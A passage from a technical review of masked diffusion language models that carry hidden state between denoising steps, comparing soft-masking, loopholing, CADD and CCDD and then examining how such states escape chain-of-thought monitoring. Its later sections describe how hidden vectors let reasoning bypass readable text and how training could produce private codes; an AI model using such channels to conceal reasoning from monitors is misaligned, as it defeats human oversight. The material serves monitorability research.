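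Zhou and colleagues show that a continuous diffusion sampler can imitate any such loop. If one pass through the block turns $\mathbf{z}$ into $\Phi(\mathbf{z})$, and the sampler takes $T$ steps of size $1/T$, it can use the update direction $T(\Phi(\mathbf{z})-\mathbf{z})$. Each step then gives

$$\mathbf{z}+\frac{1}{T}\cdot T\big(\Phi(\mathbf{z})-\mathbf{z}\big)=\Phi(\mathbf{z})$$

which is exactly one pass through the loop.

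The abstract presents this as greater expressive power, but the appendix qualifies the claim by also proving the reverse, that a looped transformer with time as an input can follow a deterministic diffusion sampler as closely as desired. So neither is strictly more powerful in its final outputs. Diffusion with fresh noise can follow random paths that a deterministic loop can't, but a loop with random inputs could in principle match the final distribution.

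### What training finds

The construction proves that a suitable update direction exists, but diffusion training doesn't optimize for it. The loss trains the network to predict the encoder's vector for the finished text, whereas a loop that solves a puzzle might need to store partial results that are very different from that vector. CCDD's vectors are therefore more constrained than the theory suggests, although the network can still use its earlier estimates.

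Diffusion training has a practical advantage over looping. A looped transformer usually learns only from its final output, so its intermediate states have no targets, and it can fail when it runs for a different number of loops than in training. Training it for $T$ loops also takes $T$ passes per update. A diffusion model needs only one pass per update, with a target at a random noise level.

Continuous diffusion models of text have nevertheless usually performed worse than discrete ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to less engineering effort and to three difficulties: the model has to choose from a continuous space instead of a finite list, plain embeddings make poor targets, and the resulting vectors can be hard to convert to a consistent sequence of words. They designed CCDD to ease all three by using contextual vectors as targets and visible tokens to narrow the possibilities.

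Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *CANDI*, attribute the poor performance of continuous diffusion on text to large vocabularies. By their formulas, when noise hides the identity of half the tokens, the correct token still ranks ahead of about 99.9% of the others in a vocabulary of 50,257, compared with about 92% in a vocabulary of 27 characters. With a large vocabulary, denoising is therefore almost trivial at noise levels that leave enough tokens identifiable to provide context. CANDI keeps some tokens clean and adds Gaussian noise to the rest, so it can set the number of identifiable tokens separately from the noise level. In their tests, purely continuous models came close to MDLM on text split into characters but failed badly on OpenWebText. On OpenWebText, CANDI beat MDLM with fewer than 64 steps and matched it at 64.

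The claim that continuous models lag may also be becoming outdated. *CoDAR* (2026) calls them "More Powerful Than You Think" in its subtitle, and *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a paper that claims in its title that they scale competitively with discrete ones.

### Perplexity on web text and news

CCDD's main results are perplexities on held-out text, from models trained for a million updates on sequences of 128 tokens for One Billion Word and 512 for OpenWebText. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the encoders require different vocabularies and a larger vocabulary raises perplexity.

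| Dataset | Encoder | CCDD network | MDLM | CCDD | Parameters, MDLM | Parameters, CCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | Qwen3 | MDiT | 39.17 | 29.22 | 92.1M | 92.1M |
| One Billion Word | Qwen3 | MMDiT | 39.17 | 25.76 | 92.1M | 216.2M |
| OpenWebText | RoBERTa | MoEDiT | 27.39 | 24.56 | 92.1M | 104.0M |
| OpenWebText | Qwen3 | MMDiT | 33.78 | 27.24 | 92.1M | 216.2M |

Only the first row compares networks of equal size, and CCDD's perplexity there is 25% lower. In the second and fourth rows, CCDD has more than twice as many parameters as the baseline, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of size. In the third row, CCDD's advantage shrinks to 5% when it is compared with GIDD+, a stronger discrete baseline that scored 25.82.

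The baseline of 39.17 may also be weak. Shariatian, Simsekli and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-Augmented Discrete Diffusion Models*, trained an MDLM on the same dataset with Qwen's vocabulary and reached 31.47. Their network was twice as large but had less than a third of the training.

The stated training totals, 33 billion and 131 billion tokens, are half what the batch sizes and text lengths imply. Shariatian and colleagues count the same way and call this the classical accounting, probably because masks replace half the tokens on average. This convention would also explain the doubled total in the CADD paper, so CADD probably did not train longer than MDLM.

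### How much the encoder gives away

Like CADD's, these perplexities measure only token prediction, not the generation of the vectors. If the vectors encode the hidden words, they give the network part of the answer, and the perplexities don't account for that information.

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove this information before measuring the scores in the table. With RoBERTa, they encoded the partly masked text instead of the original, so the vectors contained nothing about the hidden words beyond what the visible ones imply. Qwen3-Embedding has no mask token, so they encoded the full text and then set the vectors at masked positions to zero.

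Zeroing the vectors leaves some information about the missing words. Qwen3-Embedding processes text from left to right, and its vector at each position depends on all earlier words. In "She parked the □ outside", the vector for "outside" was computed when the sentence still contained "car". The network receives a noisy version of that vector and can learn to extract the missing word from it.

The experiments don't show how much of the answer remains. With the original vectors and no zeroing, MMDiT's perplexity on OpenWebText was 11.19, compared with 27.24 in the main results. Direct access to the answer therefore lowers perplexity a lot, and even a small remainder could account for some of CCDD's advantage. Zhou and colleagues argue that their test is harder for CCDD than for MDLM, because CCDD receives noisy vectors for the visible words. But CCDD also receives the visible words, so the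 vectors can only add information.

RoBERTa's vectors don't have this leak, but they still give CCDD an advantage over plain MDLM. RoBERTa was trained to infer masked words from visible ones, and its vectors encode those inferences. The score of 24.56 therefore reflects both CCDD's network and RoBERTa. RoBERTa's training data also included OpenWebText, so it probably contained the held-out pages.

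During generation, the network has to produce the vectors itself, without the encoder. It may still benefit from having learned to imitate the encoder's vectors, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a form of knowledge distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). Their main experiments don't include an encoder trained only on the same text as the baseline, or an MDLM that learns from the encoder in some other way. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from carrying vectors between steps.

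### Generated text and puzzles

Generated text is a better test because the encoder is absent. During training, Zhou and colleagues sometimes remove all the vectors, so the finished network can also predict from tokens alone. At each step, they combine the scores that the network gives each token with and without the vectors:

$$w\cdot\text{scores with vectors}+(1-w)\cdot\text{scores without vectors}$$

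With $w=0$ the vectors have no influence on the tokens, and with $w$ above 1 the formula amplifies their influence. (The paper's text reverses the meanings of 0 and 1.) Setting $w=0$ comes close to the test missing for CADD, since the network has been trained to work without vectors.

The average negative log-probability per token under GPT-2 Large was 9.19 for MDLM, 9.06 for CCDD with $w=0$, 8.38 with $w=1$ and 8.25 with $w=1.5$. Using the vectors, by raising $w$ from 0 to 1, lowers it by 0.68, which roughly halves generative perplexity. MDLM and CCDD without the vectors score nearly the same, which suggests that the gain comes from the carried vectors and not just from better training.

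However, these values correspond to generative perplexities of about 9,800 for MDLM and 3,800 for the best CCDD setting. Shariatian and colleagues measured about 82 for their MDLM on texts of the same length from the same dataset. A difference this large suggests a fault in the sampling or scoring, or that the values are in a different unit. The results also come from only 256 texts per setting, with no measure of variety. One printed sample at $w=1.5$ uses the word "home" nine times in one paragraph.

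Shariatian and colleagues also built a model closely related to CCDD as part of their method, LADD, using Qwen3-Embedding and one vector per token. On One Billion Word, it lowered token perplexity from 31.47 to 23.66, about the same relative gain as CCDD's. Yet its generated texts scored worse than MDLM's at every compute budget, with 198 against 157 at the largest. A version with 32 vectors for 128 tokens did better than MDLM at small budgets, where a shared plan can coordinate many words drawn at once, but worse at larger ones.

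The ICML version of the CCDD paper adds tests of knowledge and reasoning. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, two RoBERTa-based CCDD models averaged 39.5% and 39.6%, compared with 37.6% for MDLM. Random guessing would score about 37.5%, so MDLM shows almost no knowledge on these tests and CCDD only a little.

CCDD and a looped transformer both solved Sudoku perfectly. CCDD did better on Countdown with four numbers and on 3-SAT, where the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These results fit the expectation that a carried state helps most when the visible tokens determine the answer, but they don't show that CCDD's greater theoretical power explains its better scores. The looped transformer also carries a continuous state, and the two models are trained very differently.

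## What the methods carry and how far their results can be compared

Besides the tokens and masks, each method passes something different to the next denoising step. The sizes in this table are for the small models, whose vectors have 768 numbers.

| Method | Carried object | Positions | From step to step | Size per position | Extra training cost | Extra generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
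| Standard decoding | Nothing | None | – | 0 | None | None |
| Soft-masking | Mask mixed with the top 3 tokens | Retained masks | Rebuilt | 3 token names, 3 numbers | Second run, about twice the time | 12.5% |
| Spherical soft-masking | The same, mixed along an arc | Retained masks | Rebuilt | 3 token names, 3 numbers | Second run in half the updates | As soft-masking, plus the arc |
| Latent refinement decoding | Mask mixed with the tokens that hold 90% of the probability | Retained masks | Rebuilt | 1 name and 1 number per candidate | None | 15% per step, but often fewer steps |
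| Loopholing | Last hidden vector | All | Accumulates | 768 numbers | About 30% more time | Cannot skip idle steps |
| CADD | Noisy token embedding | Retained masks | Accumulates, with early steps fading | 768 numbers | Almost none | Cannot skip idle steps |
| CCDD | Noisy contextual vector | All | Accumulates, with early steps fading | Depends on the encoder (32 in one test) | Frozen encoder processes the training text | Depends on the network |

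Rebuilding and accumulating differ in degree, because each new soft mask also depends indirectly on the previous one. Soft-masking carries forward a few candidates and their weights from the earlier computation, while loopholing carries forward 768 numbers.

Soft-masking and loopholing each add a forward pass to most updates, but soft-masking made training take 2.2 times as long and loopholing only 1.3 times. Part of the reason may be that soft-masking needs all 50,257 token scores from its first pass, while loopholing can stop that pass at the hidden vector. The two groups also used different hardware and code.

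Researchers disagree about how much computation CCDD adds. Hersche and colleagues write that it doubles the length of the network's input. Zhou and colleagues report that their simplest network, MDiT, adds no parameters or arithmetic outside the embedding layers, so the objection doesn't apply to every version. Amplifying the vectors' influence on the tokens does add computation, because each step then needs one run with the vectors and one without.

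### How much fits into each carried state

This example uses a sequence of 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,258 entries, including the mask. Choosing one entry conveys at most $\log_2 50{,}258 = 15.6$ bits. A top-3 soft mask has four mixing weights that add to 1, so three are free. The table assumes 16 bits for each stored number.

| Passed on | Bits per position | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
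| Token or mask | 15.6 | 2.0 kilobytes |
| Soft mask, top token only | 31.6 | 4.0 kilobytes |
| Soft mask, top 3 tokens | 94.9 | 12.1 kilobytes |
| Loopholing vector | 12,288 | 1.57 megabytes |
| Full predicted distribution | 804,112 | 103 megabytes |

The loopholing vectors for the whole sequence contain 786,432 numbers and take about 130 times as much storage as top-3 soft masks at every position. The gap widens during generation because soft masks disappear as the sampler commits tokens, while loopholing keeps a vector at every position.

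These figures are upper limits, and nobody has measured how much of this capacity the networks use. Some of it is unusable. The layer normalisation in loopholing removes each vector's mean and scale, which leaves 766 free numbers. In CADD, noise limits how much the vector can convey about the network's estimate, to at most 384 bits for 768 numbers when signal and noise are equally strong.

The network may also use little of what it receives. Soft masks with one candidate did about as well as soft masks with three, at a third of the size. Jo and colleagues varied how long the hidden vector persists, but not how much of it the next step receives. Rounding the vector more and more coarsely, or cutting it to fewer dimensions, would show how small it can be before the generated text gets worse.

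### One baseline, two scores

The soft-masking and loopholing papers both train a 169-million-parameter MDLM for a million updates on OpenWebText. Both generate 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps and score them with GPT-2 Large, but their scores differ by a factor of two.

| Text | Generative perplexity, Hersche | Entropy, Hersche | Generative perplexity, Jo | Entropy, Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 14.8 | 5.44 | 14.88 | 5.442 |
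| Autoregressive model | 12.1 | 5.22 | 34.40 | 5.573 |
| MDLM | 50.46 | 5.450 | 108.94 | 5.637 |
| MDLM with the paper's method | 23.53 | 5.357 | 49.13 | 5.545 |

The scores for real pages agree, so the scoring does not explain the gap. Hersche and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Jo and colleagues do not give the network the diffusion time. But the autoregressive model has no diffusion time in either paper, and its scores differ even more, by a factor of 2.8.

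A better explanation is the 90% cut-off in Hersche and colleagues' sampler, since Jo and colleagues report no such cut-off. Excluding unlikely tokens makes text more predictable and less varied, and both changes appear in the table. (The autoregressive figures in the soft-masking paper come from earlier work, so other settings may differ too.)

This also weakens the uniform loopholing model's win over Jo and colleagues' autoregressive baseline, because the loopholing model's score of 28.76 is far above the 12.1 in the other paper. A fair comparison would apply the same cut-off to both models.

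Comparing each method with its own baseline doesn't make the results fully comparable, because sampling settings affect ratios too. MDLM's generative perplexity is 3.2 times as high as the autoregressive model's in one paper and 4.2 times as high in the other. Loopholing lowers generative perplexity by 55% from its baseline and soft-masking by 53%, so the difference of two percentage points is meaningless. After 100,000 updates of adapting an existing MDLM, the reductions are 47% for loopholing and 29% for soft-masking. This larger gap suggests that loopholing adapts better, though it could still depend on the cut-off.

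### Perplexity for a different generator

Held-out perplexity doesn't depend on how the sampler draws tokens. Soft-masking and loopholing compute it by running the network twice on the same masked text, so the resulting bound is valid for a sampler that runs the network twice per step and then discards the state. The actual sampler runs the network once per step and keeps the state.

Held-out perplexity and generative perplexity can rank two models differently. After 200,000 updates, Jo and colleagues' adapted loopholing model has a lower held-out perplexity than the one trained from scratch, but a slightly higher generative perplexity.

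A bound for the actual process is possible, because the usual derivation still works when each prediction depends on earlier steps through a deterministic state. Take a real text $x$ and draw a random order in which its tokens become visible. Run the model through all $T$ steps, from $i=T$ down to $i=1$, with the true tokens appearing in that order, and pass the state along as in generation. With the schedule $\alpha_t=1-t$,

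$$-\log p(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}\sum_{\ell\,:\,z_i^{\ell}\ \text{is a mask}}-\log p_\theta\big(x^{\ell}\mid z_i,\,h_i\big)\right]$$

where $z_i$ is the partly masked text at step $i$ and $h_i$ the state from the steps before it. This takes $T$ runs per text instead of two. For 1,000 texts and 1,024 steps, it comes to about a million runs on single texts. Training for a million updates with 512 texts each takes at least 500 times as many, so the test would be cheap. It would also show whether an outdated state hurts prediction.

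Perplexities from different papers can also match by coincidence. Jo and colleagues report 21.90 for loopholing on OpenWebText, and Zhou and colleagues report 21.90 for one of the networks in the ICML version of their CCDD paper. But the MDLM baseline is 23.05 in the first paper and 33.78 in the second, which used a vocabulary about three times as large and texts half as long. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference in vocabulary, but not for the information that CCDD's encoder leaks.

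### Head-to-head comparisons

The widest comparison is in the appendices of the soft-masking paper, which proposes one of the methods being compared. Hersche and colleagues mostly compare their results with published numbers instead of retraining the other models. On held-out perplexity, soft-masking scores 21.47, loopholing 21.90 and MDLM 23.21. At equal compute, soft-masking scores 22.36, close to the 22.29 of GIDD+, which has no carried state, so a better training recipe achieves about as much as soft masks do.

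The lead of 0.43 over loopholing is weak evidence because the two groups used different setups. Jo and colleagues caution that batch size and hardware can influence the computed perplexity, so they use one fixed setup for all their models.

The comparison with CADD is more convincing, because the MDLM baselines in the two papers nearly agree. The table gives results at 1,024 steps.

| Model | MAUVE | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
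|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, soft-masking paper | 0.034 | 50.46 | 5.450 |
| MDLM, CADD paper | 0.042 | 51.3 | 5.46 |
| CADD, from scratch | 0.240 | 44.6 | 5.31 |
| Soft-masking, from scratch, equal forward passes | 0.596 | 24.63 | 5.374 |
| CADD, adapted from MDLM | 0.240 | 40.3 | – |
| Soft-masking, adapted from MDLM | 0.211 | 35.81 | 5.453 |

When trained from scratch, soft-masking is far ahead of CADD on both measures, and its text is slightly more varied, so repetition does not explain the lead. The adapted models, each given roughly 50 billion tokens of extra training, are much closer. Soft-masking has the lower generative perplexity but also a slightly lower MAUVE, which varied a lot between seeds. With half the updates, its MAUVE was 0.259. Soft-masking therefore seems to need long training to gain its lead, and anyone adapting an existing model has less reason to prefer it over CADD.

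Hersche and colleagues also plot generative perplexity against entropy for soft-masking, CADD and CANDI, the hybrid model from Pynadath and colleagues. This is a good way to compare methods because it shows whether a model's text has become more fluent but less varied. But they read the CANDI values off a published figure. Those values come from varying the sampling temperature, while the soft-masked model used the 90% cut-off, so the plot compares sampling choices as well as models.

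They do not compare generated text with loopholing, because they consider the results too different. They claim that loopholing fails when added to an already trained model, but Jo and colleagues' published paper reports an experiment in which such a model improves within 10,000 updates.

The 2026 comparisons by Nigam, Kawamura and Deschenaux and their colleagues don't fill this gap, because none of them sets soft-masking against loopholing.

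### Shared tests in separate papers

Loopholing and CCDD were both tested on Countdown with four numbers, using models with six million parameters. Their masked diffusion baselines nearly agree, at 51.5% in the loopholing paper under the original scoring rule and 52.0% in the CCDD paper. Loopholing raises the score to 60.6% under that rule, while CCDD reaches 67.8% with two steps and 73.7% with three. These results favour CCDD if it was scored by the same rule. The loopholing paper also reports a result under a stricter check, for which there is no CCDD score.

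Soft-masking and latent refinement decoding share a larger model, the instruction-tuned Dream-7B. The table shows accuracy when the decoder commits one token per step.

| Benchmark | Unmodified, soft-masking paper | With soft-masking | Unmodified, latent refinement paper | With latent refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 57.9 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 60.9 |
| MBPP | 57.8 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
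| GSM8K | 82.0 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| MATH-500 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 38.6 | 41.8 |

The unmodified model's score differs by 1.1 to 7.0 points between the papers, and the largest gain from either method is 4.8 points. On MATH-500, the two methods reach almost the same score, although *Latent Refinement Decoding* reports a gain and the soft-masking paper by Hersche and colleagues reports a loss. The papers also differ in output length. Hersche and colleagues allow 768 tokens on HumanEval and 256 on GSM8K, while the latent refinement results compared here use 512 throughout. Benchmark versions can differ too. Hersche and colleagues note that some papers report higher MBPP scores for Dream because they use a cleaned subset of the problems.

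CADD's code results are even harder to compare with these, because Zheng and colleagues started from a different base model, DiffuCoder, and used different evaluation software. Model sizes across the papers range from six million to eight billion parameters, and the six methods have no model size or task in common.

### An experiment that would rank them

The most useful missing comparison is between soft-masking and loopholing. Both can start from the same released MDLM, and training each for 100,000 more updates would be practical. Five seeds each of plain masks, soft masks and loopholing would take under 6,000 GPU-hours, based on the training times Hersche and colleagues measured on four A100 GPUs and allowing 30% extra for loopholing. Including CADD would add about as many hours as the plain model. The winner would then need a second test from scratch, because soft-masking built up a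 lead over CADD in long training.

All versions should generate text with the same sampler at several cut-offs, so that each produces a curve of generative perplexity against entropy. The comparison should count runs of the network rather than steps. Each method also needs a control that runs twice per step and discards its state, which would separate the benefit of carrying information from that of extra computation. The test should also include Sudoku and strictly scored Countdown, because a carried state should help most there.

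For a fair comparison, CCDD would need an encoder trained only on the same text as the other models, or the other models would need access to CCDD's encoder. Latent refinement decoding could run on the plain model as a reference for how much the trained methods add.

If soft-masking matched loopholing at the same entropy and number of runs, a few likely tokens and their weights would be enough, and the other 99% of loopholing's storage would be unnecessary. If loopholing did better, shrinking its vector until the advantage disappeared would show how much of the vector the network needs.

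## What a reader of the intermediate text can no longer see

In standard masked diffusion decoding, each step receives only the partly filled text from the step before. A carried state adds numbers that a reader of the text can't see. This reduces legibility, the extent to which a person or monitoring program can tell from readable output what information a model is using. No published study seems to have measured legibility for any of the six methods. The best available evidence comes from how each method works and from a study of DiffusionGemma, whose carried state resembles a soft mask.

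### Why readable intermediate text matters

The case for readable intermediate text comes mainly from work on autoregressive models. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text gives overseers a rare opportunity, because a monitor, often another language model, can read it and flag signs of planned misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in a task often write phrases such as "Let's hack" while doing so.

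Korbak and colleagues base part of their argument on the architecture of autoregressive Transformers. When such a model produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. The researchers expect people to understand most of this text because models learn to write from human language, but they warn that shorter reasoning can stay hidden and that a model might use words in ways nobody can decode.

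Loopholing feeds the last block's output back into the first block as a vector, so this argument's assumption that no such route exists does not hold. Korbak and colleagues list architectures that reason in continuous vectors among the threats to monitoring, and suggest studying hybrids that keep part of the reasoning visible. All six methods are hybrids in this sense, since they still pass tokens from step to step.

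*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) says that most frontier models still reasoned in text in June 2026. It adds that recent models can also do more without writing anything down, such as combining several facts in one run of the network, and that whether frontier models will move their reasoning into vectors is an open question. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that if they do, developers might have to train another model to translate the reasoning into text.

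*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text includes everything the answer depended on. States carried between steps mainly threaten coverage, because the visible words stay readable but no longer contain everything the next step uses.

### What standard decoding already hides

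Standard decoding also hides some of the computation. A reader can't see what the twelve blocks of a small model compute within each step, or tell from "she □ green tea" why the network produced "green" rather than "black". Words appear in a random order, which differs from the order in which the network determined them, and early in a run the text is mostly masks.

Each step starts from readable text alone, so nothing the network computed earlier can influence the next step unless it appears in the text. Someone with the network and the current text can recompute the next prediction exactly, or change a word and see how the prediction changes.

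Engels and colleagues use a measure called opaque serial depth, from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah. It is roughly the longest chain of sequential computation that doesn't pass through a state people can interpret. Counted in Transformer blocks, it is 12 for a standard 169M model, however many steps the model takes. Loopholing raises it to 12,288 over 1,024 steps if nobody can read the vectors. This is an upper limit, and the network may use far less.

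The methods differ in how much of this depth a reader could recover.

| Method | Can the state be written in words? | Does it persist? | Does it add anything at committed tokens? | Can it be removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft masks | Yes, as weighted candidates | Rebuilt at every step | No | Yes, the network also handles plain masks |
| Loopholing | Partly, through the output layer | Accumulates | Yes | Yes, training includes zero vectors |
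| CADD | Yes, as a weighted history plus noise | Fades gradually | No | Not cleanly, the network always trains with a vector |
| CCDD | Not directly | Fades gradually | Yes | Yes, training sometimes omits the vectors |

### Soft masks as lists of candidates

A soft mask is the easiest state to print. Hersche and colleagues printed the soft masks for their eight-token example as a grid of positions and steps. Each masked cell shows the most likely token on a green background that darkens with confidence, so a reader can see the top candidates change and the confidence generally rise.

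The grid leaves out the other candidates and the exact weights, which the network also receives. A full log would list the three candidates at each mask with their weights, plus $\lambda$. Anyone could then rebuild the network's input from the log and the text, as they can from the text alone in standard decoding. The same log works for spherical soft-masking, and a longer one works for latent refinement decoding. In that method the log matters from the start, because the decoder can run the network up to 20 times while the visible text is still all masks.

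However, a list of candidates doesn't explain why the model prefers one of them. Suppose a model is completing "The loan application is □", and the soft mask holds "rejected" at 0.7 and "approved" at 0.3. The list shows that the model favors "rejected", but not whether that is because of the applicant's income or their postcode. To find out, someone would have to change the postcode and run the model again, which works just as well with standard decoding.

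Separate lists also don't show which candidates belong together. If one mask holds "Hong" and "Tel" and the next holds "Kong" and "Aviv", the reader can guess the pairs, but this is harder in longer passages. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, its predictions for a while mixed two versions of the reply, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. Every later word was therefore a candidate at two neighbouring positions. They saw such mixtures only where spacing was uncertain, and found no convincing case of two replies with clearly different meanings.

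Soft masks are easy to remove. Hersche and colleagues switched them off for part of the run in one test and faded them out linearly in another. Fading kept about two thirds of the average accuracy gain on code and mathematics. These tests measure how much the state contributes to the answers, but not whether a reader of the text could have predicted its effect.

### What DiffusionGemma's carried state contains

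DiffusionGemma is the only model of this kind whose carried state has been studied in detail for legibility. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 25.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned from the autoregressive Gemma 4. It refines each block of 256 tokens in about 12 runs of the network, starting from random tokens instead of masks. Each step also receives an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the previous prediction. This resembles soft masking, but it uses no mask embedding and applies at every position and over the whole vocabulary.

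If nobody can interpret these averages, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can, it is 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts it to about a third.)

To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues restricted the averages to either the eight most likely tokens or all tokens with a probability above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly so that it carried no information. Neither restriction lowered performance on their coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a printed list of top candidates would be, because the restricted model had only those tokens and their exact weights to work from. They didn't test whether rounding the weights would matter.

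They then used 800 user prompts to check what the named tokens were. A token counted as explained if it matched the final word at its position or within ten positions on either side, or was one of the 50 tokens most similar to such a word. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained, even in the first steps. Up to about 1,070 tokens could qualify at each position, but that is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so random words would rarely qualify, though commas and words like "the" often would. Many of the eight most likely tokens were unexplained late in a run, when the model usually gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to noise.

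In one case, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs it often predicted the 3 first, used it to compute the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so a reader of the finished answer can't see the 3. A masked model with soft masks could do the same while the position stays masked, and the only record would be the candidate list.

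Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor can infer specific facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and answer. In one type of test, they change the prompt to alter the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the change in reasoning. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, although DiffusionGemma's chains of thought are shorter, which tends to make monitoring harder.

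This result may depend on generating in blocks. Each new block starts with an empty carried state, so the model can get information from earlier blocks only through their text. The responses in these tests spanned many blocks, and the study has no results for reasoning that fits inside one. The small models with soft masks or loopholing generate all 1,024 tokens as a single block and never clear the state. Generating in shorter blocks would limit how far any of these methods can carry hidden information.

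### Reading a loopholing vector through the output layer

The obvious way to read a loopholing vector is to put it through the model's output layer, which returns the prediction from the step that produced the vector. In general, the vector could be recovered from a complete table of exact probabilities, as long as the layer's linear map has full column rank, meaning that no two vectors give the same scores. If the layer first normalises the vector, its mean and scale can't be recovered from the table, but the next step doesn't receive those either.

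No one could read such a table at every position, and a short list gives much less information. The exact probabilities of three tokens give three equations for 766 free numbers, which leaves 763 undetermined, constrained only by the remaining tokens being unlikely. If a token rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the printed list looks the same, but the token's score rises by 2.3, as much as the gap between a token at 5% and one at 50%. The next step receives the vector behind these scores, so a shift that looks negligible as a probability can greatly change that step's input.

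Nobody has measured whether the network uses such differences. Deschenaux and colleagues compared hidden vectors with averaged token embeddings and got mixed results. DiffusionGemma's results don't settle the question either, because its carried state is always a mixture of token embeddings, whereas a loopholing vector can point in any direction.

The vectors also remain at positions where tokens have been committed, so two runs can make different predictions even when every visible word is the same. An auditor could still recover the vectors exactly by replaying the whole run, because the sequence of partial texts determines them, but this would not make them easier to interpret.

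Other tools might recover more information from the vector than the output layer does. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, here chosen from about 16,000. A language model then describes what each direction responds to, and another checks the description by using it to predict which texts will activate that direction. The method also works at masked positions, so it could describe what the vector there is coming to represent before any word appears.

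Adding one of these directions at every denoising step pushed the text towards the matching concept. In the deepest layer tested in Dream-7B, this steering scored up to 0.38 on a measure that combines the strength of the concept with fluency, compared with −0.02 in the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. Both diffusion models used standard decoding, so the results show that late vectors contain directions people can name, but they don't show what a loopholing model would carry in those vectors. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), another early study of the internal mechanisms of masked diffusion models, analyses how they learn from examples in the prompt.

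Engels and colleagues cite studies of autoregressive models that reason in vectors instead of text. In those studies, applying the output layer to the carried vectors revealed intermediate reasoning steps, and editing the vectors changed the model's behaviour as expected. But Engels and colleagues struggled to get the same technique to work on the layers inside DiffusionGemma's network.

Training may matter as much as architecture. Loopholing uses a stop-gradient, so its training puts little direct pressure on the model to develop a private code. Methods that backpropagate the loss through several steps can add that pressure, and when Jo and colleagues tried this, they suspected that the model depended on particular vector patterns. Reinforcement learning on final answers could have a similar effect. DiffusionGemma's training included some reinforcement learning and its state remained mostly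 readable, but Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount could make such states much more opaque.

### Noisy vectors in CADD and CCDD

CADD's vectors look harder to read than soft masks because they contain random noise. With the hard estimate, however, they have an exact description in words. Each step mixes the old vector with the embedding of the likeliest token and some fresh noise. Suppose that token is "coffee" while $\bar\gamma$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and "tea" while it rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Leaving out the fresh noise, the result is

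$$0.30\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{tea}}+0.18\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{coffee}}+0.51\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}}$$

where $\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}}$ is the vector before both steps. Expanding that vector in the same way, back to the start of the run, gives a weighted history of the likeliest tokens plus noise that contains nothing about the text. One token name per mask and step, together with the random numbers, would therefore be a complete log. With the soft estimate, the log would need the whole predicted distribution instead of one name.

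Someone without the log could look for the token embedding closest to the vector, but if the vector lies between "tea" and "coffee", the search returns only one of them. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a worse failure in purely continuous text models, whose vectors can drift so far from every token that rounding to the nearest one gives an arbitrary word. In CADD such a word would mislead only the reader, because the sampler doesn't choose its tokens this way.

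CCDD has no history of named tokens, because the network estimates each clean vector directly. However, its vectors imitate those of a known encoder. If they imitate RoBERTa's last layer, RoBERTa's output layer could turn them into word predictions. Whichever encoder they imitate, a reader could also encode several candidate texts and see which one the vectors resemble most.

Both options should work best near the end of a run. Early in the run, a model trained with squared error tends to estimate an average over many possible texts, which may not resemble any of them. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) raises the general question of whether a run reaches a region where a decoder can read its state, and how anyone would know.

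CCDD also keeps its vectors after it commits tokens. Once "bank" is in the text, the word's vector may still indicate whether it refers to a river or a financial institution, which the reader has to infer from the surrounding words.

### A test of hidden influence

Legibility could be tested directly by changing the carried state while leaving the text alone. Let $z$ be the visible text at some step, $h$ the carried state, and $\tilde h(z)$ a state rebuilt from $z$ with one extra run of the network. The hidden influence at that step is

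$$I=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,:\,z_i\ \text{is a mask}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_i(\cdot\mid z,h)\,\Big\|\,p_i(\cdot\mid z,\tilde h(z))\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of masks. If $I$ is zero, someone with the network and the current text could have forecast the prediction exactly. Suppose the carried state gives "drank" 0.63 and "made" 0.20, the rebuilt one gives them 0.45 and 0.38, and the other verbs are unchanged. The divergence at that mask is 0.084, or 0.12 bits.

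The full test would have four parts:

1. Log the text, the carried state and the random draws at every step.
2. At selected steps, reset the state to its starting value or replace it with the rebuilt one, and measure the change in the next prediction.
3. Let both versions finish with the same random draws, and compare the final answers.
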